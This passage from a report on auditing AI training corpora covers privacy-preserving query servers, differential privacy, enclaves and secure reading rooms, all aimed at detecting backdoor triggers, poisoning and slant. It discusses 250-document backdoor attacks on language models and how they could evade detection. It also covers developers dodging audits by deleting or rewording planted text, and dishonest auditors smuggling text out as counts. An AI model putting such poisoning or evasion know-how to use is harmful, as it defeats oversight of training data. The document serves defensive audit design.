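- The partners already knew which documents concerned the three agents, so they could calculate precision and recall. A real auditor would have no such list.
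- EleutherAI was a willing partner. A hostile owner could have refused the program, changed the data or altered the summary.
- A corpus of 15 billion documents is about 75,000 times as large.

A larger corpus produces more false alarms. The "RSV" search returned about 0.03 per cent of the documents, and 89 per cent of those were false alarms. At the same rates, it would return about 69,000 false alarms from a corpus of 260 million documents and four million from one of 15 billion. EleutherAI could review 60 documents before releasing a summary, but nobody could review four million.

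Companies have used PySyft on other kinds of private data. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* reports that four outside researchers studied records of how people used the video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. The software added noise to their results under a privacy budget the companies set. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that researchers in the Dailymotion study found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. So some companies will run outsiders' code on confidential data, at least when they can approve each question.

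### Two counts that expose one person

A minimum count stops a server from revealing a single person directly, but users can often get the same information by differencing, which means subtracting one count from another, as in the example of a village's only five-year-old.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose that an auditor may count the documents that match any description, and asks two questions:

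| Query | Count |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention a certain clinic and depression | 212 |
| The same, leaving out any that mention Maria Lind | 211 |

Both counts are far above any likely minimum. But the difference shows that exactly one document mentions Maria Lind, the clinic and depression together.

Rounding to the nearest five does not solve the problem, even though both answers become 210. The auditor can add a page that is almost certainly in the corpus, such as a Wikipedia article, to both counts. The totals are then 213 and 212, which round to 215 and 210. An auditor who did not know the exact totals could try adding zero, one, two, three and four such pages. If the two original counts differ by one, the rounded answers will differ at exactly one of those five steps, so ten queries are enough.

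Careful checkers look for pairs like this. HBS (2026), the service that gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, tells them to compare the counts within each output to make sure nobody can work out a small number. That is practical for a few tables in one project, but after a thousand answers to several auditors, the checker would have to consider every earlier answer and the sums and differences of several answers.

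### Removing the noise

Another defence is to add a little random noise to each answer. If the noise were different each time, a user could ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers to estimate the true one. Designers have therefore tried to add the same noise whenever a question is repeated, but attackers have found ways round this.

TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census tables, combines several of these controls. It limits the kinds of question people can ask, returns zero for very small counts and adds a small whole number, positive or negative, to the others. It adds the same number whenever two questions select exactly the same people.

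Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, broke this protection with questions that select different people but must lead to the same true answer. For example, the number of residents in a suburb equals those under 30 plus those aged 30 and over, and the same is true if the split is at 40. Each split counts different groups, so it gets different noise. If each answer can be wrong by up to two, with every error equally likely, the average from 200 such splits typically misses the true total by only about 0.14, so rounding it to a whole number almost always gives the exact figure.

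The attack recovered every count in a column with more than a hundred possible values, using 400 queries for each value. It also recovered small counts that the software had replaced with zero. For ethical reasons, the researchers ran it on artificial data processed with the same algorithm instead of the live census. They concluded that the best defence is to add more noise as people ask more questions, which is also how differential privacy works.

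Diffix, a commercial system, allowed much freer questions and put no limit on their number. It added noise to its answers in two parts. One depended on the wording of each condition in the question, and the other also depended on which people matched. The same question therefore always got the same answer. The company behind Diffix said the results were anonymous under European data protection law.

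*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the noise added to a system's answers can itself reveal facts about individuals. The attacker already knows a few facts about a victim and wants to learn another, such as whether she has a certain illness. The attacker asks two versions of a question about people with the illness, one of which is worded to exclude the victim. If she does not have the illness, both versions match the same people and much of the noise cancels out. If she does, the noise differs. The attacker then repeats the test by adding conditions that produce new noise without changing who matches.

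Across four real data sets, this attack inferred the secret fact for at least 93 per cent of people, with an accuracy of 93 to 97 per cent. It typically took about 300 queries per person. Another version used at most 32 queries per person, targeted 55 per cent of people and was right 92 per cent of the time, so a modest limit on queries would not have stopped it.

### Too many accurate answers

TableBuilder and Diffix had particular design flaws, but no server can safely answer too many questions too accurately, whatever kind of noise it uses. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003).

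They imagined a database of *n* people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1. An attacker can choose any group of people and ask how many have a 1. Each answer may be off by up to *E*. The attacker asks about many random groups, then searches for a list of *n* zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within *E*.

Suppose a candidate list is wrong about *d* people. Some of these errors cancel out within a random group, but the list's total will still typically differ from the true total by something on the order of √*d*. If *E* is much smaller than that difference, some of the answers will rule the list out. So when *E* is much smaller than √*n*, any list not ruled out is right about nearly everyone. With a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so errors of about ten per answer would protect very few of them. The number of questions the attacker needs grows only slightly faster than the number of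 people.

The US Census Bureau ran the largest practical test, a simulated attack on its own 2010 tables. It rebuilt a record for each of the 308.7 million people in the census, giving their census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In an early version of the experiment, 46 per cent of the rebuilt records exactly matched a real one.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing, and likened the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. A large block has residents of many ages and both sexes, so an invented record will often match someone by luck. In their simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

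The Bureau's researchers and their colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), showing that an attacker could tell from the published tables alone that the rebuilt records, with ages grouped into 38 bands, were perfect in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. They also studied people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours, because guessing the most common answer fails for them. For 3.4 million such people in the perfectly rebuilt blocks, an attacker could infer the census answer on race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

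This reply is convincing on the point that matters most for privacy, which is that chance does not explain why the attack worked so well on unusual people. Chance may still explain many of the matches for typical people.

For a training corpus, the risk depends on how freely auditors can choose groups of documents. Asghar and Kaafar could not see how to carry out a full reconstruction through TableBuilder because its menus are too restrictive. A job server that accepts any program would make the groups easy to choose. For example, a program could turn each document into a number and count only the documents with even numbers, effectively a random half of the corpus. An audit server would therefore need to limit which documents a program can count and how many answers the server returns, or add enough calibrated noise to cover all the answers together.

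### Running a classifier inside the server

Existing servers work with tables, but the same idea could work for text if a program first turned each document into a few numbers. The auditor would supply this program, a classifier that scores each document for signs of poisoning, harmful content or slant. The developer would run it on the whole corpus in a sealed system with no internet connection. Only counts would leave the system, such as the number of documents in each score band for each source and stage of training.

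This works best for detecting slant. If 1 per cent of a 260-million-document corpus favours one company, that is 2.6 million documents, and rounding the count to the nearest thousand would make no practical difference. Breaking the count down by source would show whether the slant comes from, say, one supplier of example conversations. The auditor would still have to allow for the classifier's mistakes.

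Known phrases are also easy to count. A rule that withholds counts of seven or fewer would hide two copies of a suspected trigger but not 250. The minimum counts that protect patients would therefore not by themselves hide an attack of the size Souly and colleagues tested.

Unknown triggers are much harder, because an auditor can't tell from a count which flags are correct. If a classifier raises 260,000 false alarms in the corpus of 260 million documents, as in the earlier example, random variation would typically change that total by about 500, which is more than the 250 planted documents would add. If the classifier wrongly flags only one clean document in a million, the auditor would expect about 260 flags from a clean corpus and 510 from a poisoned one. That difference would be obvious only if the auditor knew what to expect from a clean corpus, and nobody can be sure that any existing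 corpus of that size is clean.

A second program on the server could compare the flagged documents, look for phrases that occur in many of them but almost nowhere else, and report how many documents share each phrase. An answer such as "240 flagged documents share one otherwise rare phrase" would be good evidence of a problem and would reveal no text. But some groups would be copied legal notices or advertisements. Others might share the name of a person in the news, so someone would have to check the phrase before it left the server. The method would also miss triggers that depend on a situation rather than a phrase.

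Counts therefore suit some questions much better than others. Similarly, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that asking whether a data set contains a given item could help to identify copyright violations, but is probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful content. In an audit for unknown triggers, a query server could reduce millions of documents to a short list, but somebody would still have to read the documents on it.

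### Programs that carry text out

A server that returns only numbers can still leak text, because a program can encode text as numbers. For example, a program could find a private person's ten-digit phone number and return it as the "number of documents flagged", which would look like a plausible count in a corpus of 15 billion documents. A number between zero and 15 billion can encode about seven letters, so a thousand such numbers could leak about 7,000 letters, or two to three pages of text.

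The obvious safeguard is to allow fewer and less precise answers. If an audit of 260 million documents returned 20 counts, each rounded to the nearest thousand, each count would have about 260,000 possible values. Together, the counts could reveal at most about 76 letters of text, enough for a name and a phone number but not for a document. Every further round of queries would add to that total.

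The developer can also read the auditor's code for suspicious lines, such as one that returns a phone number in a program meant to count documents. Banning certain commands, as LISSY does, can automate some of this checking, although a general programming language offers many more ways to hide something. A safer design would let the auditor supply only the classifier and have the developer's approved program do all the counting. Error messages and log files need the same care as results.

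Reading the code is not enough when the classifier is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. A dishonest auditor could train the network to give a high score to any document that mentions a particular person. The developer could test it on examples before running it, but would have the same difficulty as an auditor who questions a model with a secret loyalty. Limits on the output are therefore more dependable than a review of the classifier.

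A language model that reads the documents and writes a report would be more useful to the auditor but more dangerous, because its report could quote or paraphrase private text. The developer could instead make the model choose from a fixed list of findings, such as "promotes a company" or "contains garbled text", and release only the number of documents with each finding.

### What the owner learns, and what it can refuse

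When the developer reviews an auditor's code, it learns what the auditor is looking for. It could then delete the relevant documents before running the search, or reword planted text so that the same search would miss it in the next audit. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

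OpenSAFELY's rule that all code must be public makes sense in medicine, where patients' records don't change in response to a research question. In an audit of a company suspected of hiding something, the same rule would warn the company what the auditors were looking for.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, might let auditors question a corpus without seeing it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that an enclave can decrypt data sent to it and produce a fingerprint of the software it is running. Two parties can therefore put their secrets into the same enclave after agreeing on the program that will use them. Anthropic and the UK AISI tried this in 2024 with a public model and public biology questions. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the testing code but not the questions.

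Google DeepMind went further in 2026 and let outsiders test a commercial model this way. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) add in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service. The pilot did not test training data, and running a classifier over billions of documents would be a much larger job.

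Keeping the auditor's code secret also makes smuggling easier, because the developer can't check it. The arrangement from the 2024 trial is a reasonable compromise. The developer could read and approve the program that searches and counts, while the enclave kept the search terms secret. Minimum counts and limited output would make it harder to use those terms to look up private individuals. If the secret part were a neural network, a neutral third party could test it first, although Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may be reluctant to give up that much control.

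A simpler option is to hide the query among decoys. An auditor who suspects that a model favours a particular politician could ask for the same counts for 1,000 public figures. The developer would have to provide all the counts without knowing which person the auditor was interested in, and the other 999 would give the auditor a baseline.

None of these methods helps if the developer refuses. Beers and Toner note that PySyft's deployments up to early 2025 let the owner approve or reject every question. Evaluators usually work under voluntary agreements, which leaves them little bargaining power. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer rejected a question because the code could leak personal data or because it didn't want anyone to know the answer. An audit agreement could require the developer to keep a public record of its written reasons for each refusal, much as OpenSAFELY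 keeps permanent public logs of the code that researchers run. That would make unreasonable refusals more embarrassing, but only a legal duty to answer would prevent them. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that would oblige owners to cooperate with important research.

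## Does differential privacy hide the very thing the auditor is looking for?

Differential privacy hides the influence of any one protected unit, so whether it hides planted text depends mostly on how many units the attacker used. If each document is a unit, a differentially private count can reveal 250 planted documents while protecting each one. But if a unit is a whole website or user account and the attacker used only one, the same method hides the attack.

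### The definition

Take two corpora, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them has an extra document. A procedure with some randomness in its results satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of results *S*:

Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[result from *D′* is in *S*]

Adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. That factor is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Unlike minimum counts and rounding, differential privacy guarantees this limit for every document, however unusual, and whatever else the reader of the result already knows.

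A looser version adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side. A procedure that published each document in full with probability δ would meet this definition, so with 260 million documents, δ should be no larger than about 10⁻⁹.

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to satisfy the strict version. The server adds a random number to the true count, drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one unit can change the answer, which is 1 for a count of documents. The noise exceeds *t* in either direction with probability exp(−*t*/scale), so with a scale of 10 it stays within 30 about 95 per cent of the time.

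Lin and Reiter explain that releasing one result with privacy budget ε₁ and another with budget ε₂ from the same data uses a total budget of ε₁ + ε₂. If the two results come from separate sets of people, the total is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. Further analysis of the released results uses no more of the budget, as long as nobody goes back to the original data.

The protection also weakens for groups. Removing one document can change a probability by a factor of up to exp(ε), so removing *k* documents can change it by a factor of up to exp(*k*ε). This property, called group privacy, makes an audit possible.

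### One count or a thousand

Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in 250 planted documents and nowhere else in the corpus of 260 million. An auditor who suspects the phrase asks how many documents contain it, with ε = 0.1. The noise has a scale of 10, so the answer will probably lie between 220 and 280. If no documents contained the phrase, the answer would be 125 or more only about twice in a million tries.

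The definition also sets a minimum number of planted documents that any test could reliably detect. Let *S* be the results that make the auditor raise an alarm. If the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting *k* planted documents and at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, then exp(*k*ε) must be at least 95, so *k* must be at least 4.6/ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 46 documents. No test can beat this limit, but it would not have hidden Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which failed with 100 documents and worked with 250.

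Noise becomes a problem when the auditor needs to count many suspect phrases. If 1,000 phrases share a total budget of ε = 1, each gets 0.001, and the noise on each count has a scale of 1,000. Gaussian noise can be smaller because it needs to grow only with the square root of the number of phrases. With δ = 10⁻⁹, its standard deviation is about 206.

| What the auditor asks | Noise on each count | Chance that an absent phrase appears to have a count of 250 or more |
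|---|---|---|
| One count, ε = 0.1 | Laplace, scale 10 | less than one in a billion |
| 1,000 counts, total ε = 1 | Laplace, scale 1,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 counts, total ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁹ | Gaussian, standard deviation 206 | 11% |

Even with Gaussian noise, about 110 of 1,000 absent phrases would look at least as common as the real trigger.

The sparse vector technique helps when the auditor expects few of the phrases to turn up. The server sets a threshold, say 125, and adds noise to it once. It then adds fresh noise to each count and reports only whether the count is above or below the threshold. "Below" answers use up none of the budget. If the server stops after the first "above", noise of scale 2 on the threshold and 4 on each count is enough for ε = 1. The server could check all 1,000 phrases and would almost certainly pick out the right one.

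The noise grows with the number of "above" answers the auditor is allowed. Allowing ten raises the two noise scales to 20 and 40, and about 3 per cent of absent phrases would then pass by chance. Common phrases would also use up these answers, so the auditor should ask only about phrases that ought to be rare.

### Documents, accounts and websites

So far, the server has protected individual documents. If it protected whole websites instead, the noise would hide an attack whose 250 planted documents were all pages of one site. The server could count each site at most once, in which case the attack would add only one to the total. Or it could count up to 250 pages per site, but it would then have to raise the scale of the noise from 10 to 2,500.

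The next table gives the best detection rate any test could achieve with ε = 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. These rates follow directly from group privacy.

| Protected units that contain the 250 documents | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 25 | 12% |
| 46 or more | 95% or higher |

With a single unit, the auditor would do hardly better than by raising alarms at random.

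Small units are therefore better for finding attacks, but they protect people less. Someone who appears in 40 documents has a combined ε of 4 when the nominal ε is 0.1 per document, and their documents together could change the probability of a result by a factor of 55. Many chatbot users are in this position because they have long conversation histories.

The best compromise is to choose units according to who needs protection. For user conversations, the unit is the user. For commissioned examples, it could be each person who appears in them, but not the company that supplied them, which has no comparable claim to privacy. The auditor could then still see 250 examples that one supplier planted about 250 invented people. For web pages, a document is a reasonable unit when most people appear on only a few pages. The auditor would see an attacker who posted comments on 250 different sites,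 as in the scenario that Graf and colleagues studied, even if each site were a unit.

One malicious user with a single account remains a problem, but the developer can make that attack harder by limiting how many conversations it trains on from each account. If the limit is five, an attacker needs 50 accounts to plant 250 conversations, and 50 accounts are just enough for a test with ε = 0.1 to detect.

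### Phrases nobody thought to ask about

An auditor who doesn't suspect any particular phrase could ask the server for a list of phrases that occur unusually often. The standard tool is a private histogram with a release threshold. The server takes up to *m* phrases from each document, counts how many documents each phrase was taken from, and adds noise to the counts. It then publishes only the phrases with noisy counts above the threshold.

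The threshold is necessary because a phrase can reveal something merely by appearing on the list. If a person's name and diagnosis occur together in only one document, publishing that phrase with a noisy count of 14 still exposes the person. One sufficient rule uses noise of scale *m*/ε and a threshold of 1 + (*m*/ε) × ln(*m*/2δ), which keeps the chance of releasing any phrase unique to one document below δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it gives these figures:

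| Phrases each document may submit | Scale of the noise | Threshold | Would a phrase from 250 documents appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | almost certainly |
| 5 | 5 | 109 | almost certainly |
| 10 | 10 | 224 | 96% of the time |
| 20 | 20 | about 460 | almost never |

This uses much less of the privacy budget than asking about phrases one by one, because the list can be any length. But the software has to submit the trigger from every planted document, and a document of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 phrases of any given length. If the software submitted ten phrases at random from each document, the trigger would receive two or three votes. It would need to pick the phrases that look most out of place, so the method still depends on a good detector.

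A list of phrases also does not show the connection between a backdoor's trigger and its behaviour. According to *SHIP* (2026), most existing work on open-ended private discovery releases a separate noisy histogram for each attribute. An auditor might learn that a certain phrase and garbled text are both common, but not that they occur in the same documents. The server could count pairs instead, but each document contains far more pairs than single phrases, which makes it harder to choose the right ones.

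### Opening the documents

Even after a count of 247, someone would have to open the documents, and differential privacy cannot protect them at that step. Suppose the server returned the full text of one flagged document. If that document were not in the corpus, the server would have almost no chance of producing the same text. Including it would therefore raise the probability of that result from nearly zero to something substantial, which no useful value of ε allows. A list of the flagged documents' web addresses has the same problem. The server could safely release a passage that hundreds of documents share, but not the individual documents that contain it.

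A noisy count can still limit how much anyone reads. The auditor and the developer could agree that a reader may open 20 documents if a count passes 125, and none otherwise. If the count is of an exact phrase that occurs only in planted text, reading those 20 would intrude on almost nobody. If it comes from a classifier that also flagged 260,000 innocent documents, most of the 20 would be innocent. In both cases, the auditor has to account separately for the privacy lost when someone reads the documents, because ε does not measure it.

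### Protecting some records and not others

Planted documents have no claim to privacy, so another option is to protect only the genuine ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide records like this, but an auditor does not know beforehand which documents are planted.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers an agency searching a social network for terrorists or for people with an infectious disease. It calls the people the agency seeks "targeted" and everyone else "protected". The agency can learn which group a person belongs to only by investigating them, which is expensive. The protected people want to keep their lists of contacts private.

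The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until there are no contacts left to investigate. To find another group, it scores everyone else by how closely they are connected to the targets found so far, adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people in order of the noisy scores. A search that finds *k* separate groups has a total privacy budget of (*k* − 1)ε, however many people it investigates.

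The researchers tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors with artificially chosen targets. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the method found almost as many as a search without noise. The gap was larger when the groups were smaller, and both searches did badly when the targets were scattered.

An auditor who has found one planted document could use a similar search to find the rest, treating shared phrases or web hosts as contacts. But someone has to find the first one, and a careful attacker would avoid obvious links. More seriously, the privacy guarantee covers only what the final list of targets reveals about protected people's contacts. Kearns and colleagues note that an agency could achieve ε = 0 by investigating the entire population, because the list would not depend on anyone's contacts. In an audit, investigating a document means reading it, which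 is the intrusion the people in the corpus would object to.

One-sided differential privacy marks each record as sensitive or not by a rule fixed in advance. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) shows why releasing all the non-sensitive records would be a mistake. In its example, a building tracks its occupants and hides their locations only when they are in the smokers' lounge, so a refusal to say where Bob is reveals that he is there. LAION deleted harmless links along with the suspect ones so that a link's absence would not reveal that it was suspect.

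The solution is to hold back some non-sensitive records at random. The system releases each non-sensitive record, unaltered, with probability 1 − exp(−ε), which is 63 per cent when ε is 1 and 9.5 per cent when ε is 0.1. As *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) points out, a missing record is then not necessarily sensitive. Doudalis and colleagues also adapted the idea to counts, and in some cases their counts were up to 25 times as accurate as those from the best methods that protect every record.

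The auditor does not yet know which documents were planted, but a rule for marking documents as non-sensitive could use their source or contents instead. If web pages without personal details counted as non-sensitive, and all 250 planted documents had none, the auditor would receive about 158 of them in full with ε = 1. This proposal is the most practical of the three for an audit, but it has two weaknesses. An attacker could put an invented name and phone number in every planted page so that the software marked it as sensitive. The privacy guarantee also assumes that outsiders do not know how the sensitive record relates to the others, but web pages often copy and discuss each other.

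*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) uses the data set itself to determine which records to protect. A record is sensitive, and therefore protected, if it is normal or if adding or removing a few other records would make it normal. Records that are far from normal are not protected, so a system can report them accurately. This suits an auditor because nobody has to label anything beforehand.

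However, being unusual is weak evidence that a record was planted. One common definition calls a record an anomaly if very few others resemble it. By that standard, 250 similar planted documents might be normal because they resemble one another, so the scheme could keep them hidden. The only account of a rare illness would be an anomaly, and the scheme could expose the patient it describes.

### The 2020 census

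The United States adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census, after the Census Bureau's reconstruction attack had shown that the older protections were weak. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, Lin and Slavković call the census a major example of the use of differential privacy in official statistics.

The Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, up from 12.2 in a trial version a few months earlier. An ε of 19.61 allows one person's data to change the probability of some result by a factor of more than 300 million. That worst case would require an attacker to combine all the tables perfectly, and each table used only a small part of the privacy budget, but the formal guarantee is still very weak.

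Critics still complained that the figures were too inaccurate. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found that the trial version systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They also thought it would probably break the rule that electoral districts must have equal populations.

The noise averages out to zero. But the Bureau then adjusted the noisy figures so that no count was negative and the totals agreed, which can introduce bias. An auditor can avoid this problem by accepting unadjusted figures. A count of −12 would make no sense in a published census, but an auditor can still use it as evidence that a phrase is rare. An auditor also needs far fewer figures than a census publishes, which makes it easier to keep ε small.

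### Private summaries of conversations

Google has applied the method to text much like the user conversations in a training corpus. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system that summarises what people discuss with chatbots. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
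2. A private clustering method groups similar conversations.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group that appears too small.
4. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed set of about 200.
5. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words.
6. A language model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

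The last model cannot quote a conversation because it is never given one. Earlier systems relied on instructing a model to leave out personal details, which does not guarantee that it will.

The team tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a similar system without privacy protection. At the weakest privacy setting (total ε of about 17), Urania covered 72 per cent of those topics. At the strictest (total ε of about 5), it covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from roughly 3,700 to 300.

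An auditor who read only the private summaries would find them clear and plausible, and would not know that most topics were missing. When a language model compared individual summaries from the two systems, it preferred the private one 62 to 70 per cent of the time, even at the strictest privacy setting.

Larger data sets allow much stricter privacy. In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people had asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). Their total ε was at most 0.04, with one conversation as the unit of privacy, and they excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They still identified about 830 groups, on subjects such as floor plans, restaurant menus and portraits in the style of oil paintings, without reading any prompts.

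This is good evidence that outsiders could learn the main subjects of a private collection. It also suggests they could measure a slant if the system answered a fixed question about each conversation, such as whether the assistant recommends a particular company. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used 21 yes-or-no questions of this kind and published the percentages for each group.

A small attack would be much harder to see. With a total ε of 0.04, no analysis could reliably reveal fewer than 114 planted conversations. The planted conversations would also show up only if they formed their own group and the keywords included something that identified them. An odd trigger phrase is unlikely to be among 200 general keywords. Liu and colleagues also leave open how to protect users with several conversations, and a solution would hide an attacker who used a single account.

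### Training the model privately

The private training that researchers use for text generators can also cover a model's entire corpus. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, divided into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰.

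Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. They add that where data clearly belongs to particular users, it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole.

Google tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on about a million random samples of its training data and found none that it had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead used about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them word for word, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a comparable model without privacy protection. Private training reduced the copying of repeated text by only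 about 30 per cent.

Differentially private training has an advantage over private counting, where the added noise hides planted text from the auditor, because noise added during training keeps the model from learning that text. If the model can't learn anything from a few planted documents, the auditor doesn't need to find them.

The formal guarantee does not extend to 250 documents, because with ε = 2 for each sequence, their combined ε would be at least 500. In practice, differential privacy might hide more than it guarantees. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn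 it, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions.

If backdoors behave like facts, private training could block many small attacks. But this experiment was tiny, and VaultGemma, which had a much larger training run, memorised repeated passages despite a stricter ε. Planting Souly and colleagues' 250 documents in a privately trained model's corpus would test the idea directly.

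Private training makes the model considerably less capable. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of a non-private Google model of the same size and the largest version of GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

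Google puts the gap at about five years of progress. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. When Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles on scientific subjects, an automated checker found support for 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although it predates the articles the checker used, which VaultGemma had probably trained on.

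Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, say that this loss of quality and the cost of rebuilding data systems have limited the use of differential privacy in large-scale training. A company competing to sell the most capable model is unlikely to accept that loss across its whole corpus. It might use differential privacy for a small, sensitive part, such as user conversations, but that would not stop poison in the web pages.

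## Who could be allowed to read the raw text, and under what rules?

Counts can narrow a search for planted text, but someone still has to read the suspicious documents. Statistical agencies already let selected outsiders see confidential records. How much each person sees depends on who they are, where they work and what they can take away.

### Four kinds of access

Most agencies offer several versions of their data, with more detail for users they can control more closely.

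| Form of access | Who can use it | Detail in the data | What the agency controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Anyone | Low | Almost nothing |
| Licensed file | Registered users who accept its terms | Medium | Only what it can enforce through the licence |
| Remote desktop | Approved researchers with approved projects | High | The computer system and every result that leaves it |
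| On-site room | The same, often after stricter vetting | Highest | The system, the results and the room |

In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) give the examples of the US Census Bureau, which publishes small samples of answers to one of its surveys, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which lets registered users download somewhat more detailed files. Remote desktops and on-site rooms are both secure data rooms, which agencies call research data centres. Researchers can see the records there, unlike on a remote job server, but the records stay on the agency's computers. According to DRAGoN, Denmark opened the first remote centre in 2002, and by 2021 most European statistical offices had or planned one.

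A developer could divide a corpus in the same way. Anyone could search the pages that are also in Common Crawl. Approved reviewers could see flagged pages from the developer's own crawler on a remote desktop, and flagged user conversations only in an on-site room. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar five-level scheme for biological data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions, while researchers would use the most hazardous data only in secure environments.

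### The Five Safes

Britain's Office for National Statistics began using the Five Safes framework in 2003 to decide who could see its microdata, meaning records about individual people, households or firms. Agencies in several countries now use the framework, which consists of five questions. Those questions would need new answers for an AI training corpus.

| Safe | The agency's question | A possible answer for a corpus |
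|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | A written audit question, and a ban on using the text for anything else |
| People | Can we trust the users? | Trained reviewers with no stake in the developer or its rivals |
| Settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | No internet, phones or copying, and a log of every document opened |
| Data | Could the data itself reveal someone's identity? | Flagged documents only, with names masked until a reviewer needs them |
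| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything confidential? | Counts, and quotations that a checker has approved |

Agencies treat people, projects, settings, outputs and the detail in the data as five controls they can tighten or loosen. An on-site room tightly controls the first four, so it can hold very detailed data. DRAGoN calls it good practice to reduce the detail only when other controls are unsuitable. Trying the other controls first suits an audit because masking names can destroy the evidence.

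The rules on projects are the hardest to carry over. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* allows only statistical uses and prohibits regulatory and enforcement ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that, under federal law, nobody can use a person's census answers as evidence in legal proceedings without that person's consent. People can therefore answer honestly without fear that the government will use their answers against them.

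An auditor may need to give a regulator evidence against the developer. A workable rule would allow auditors to report evidence against the developer or whoever planted the text, but not against other people who appear in the training data. A reviewer looking for a backdoor who came across a user's confession to tax evasion would have to ignore it. The rule would need an exception for child abuse images.

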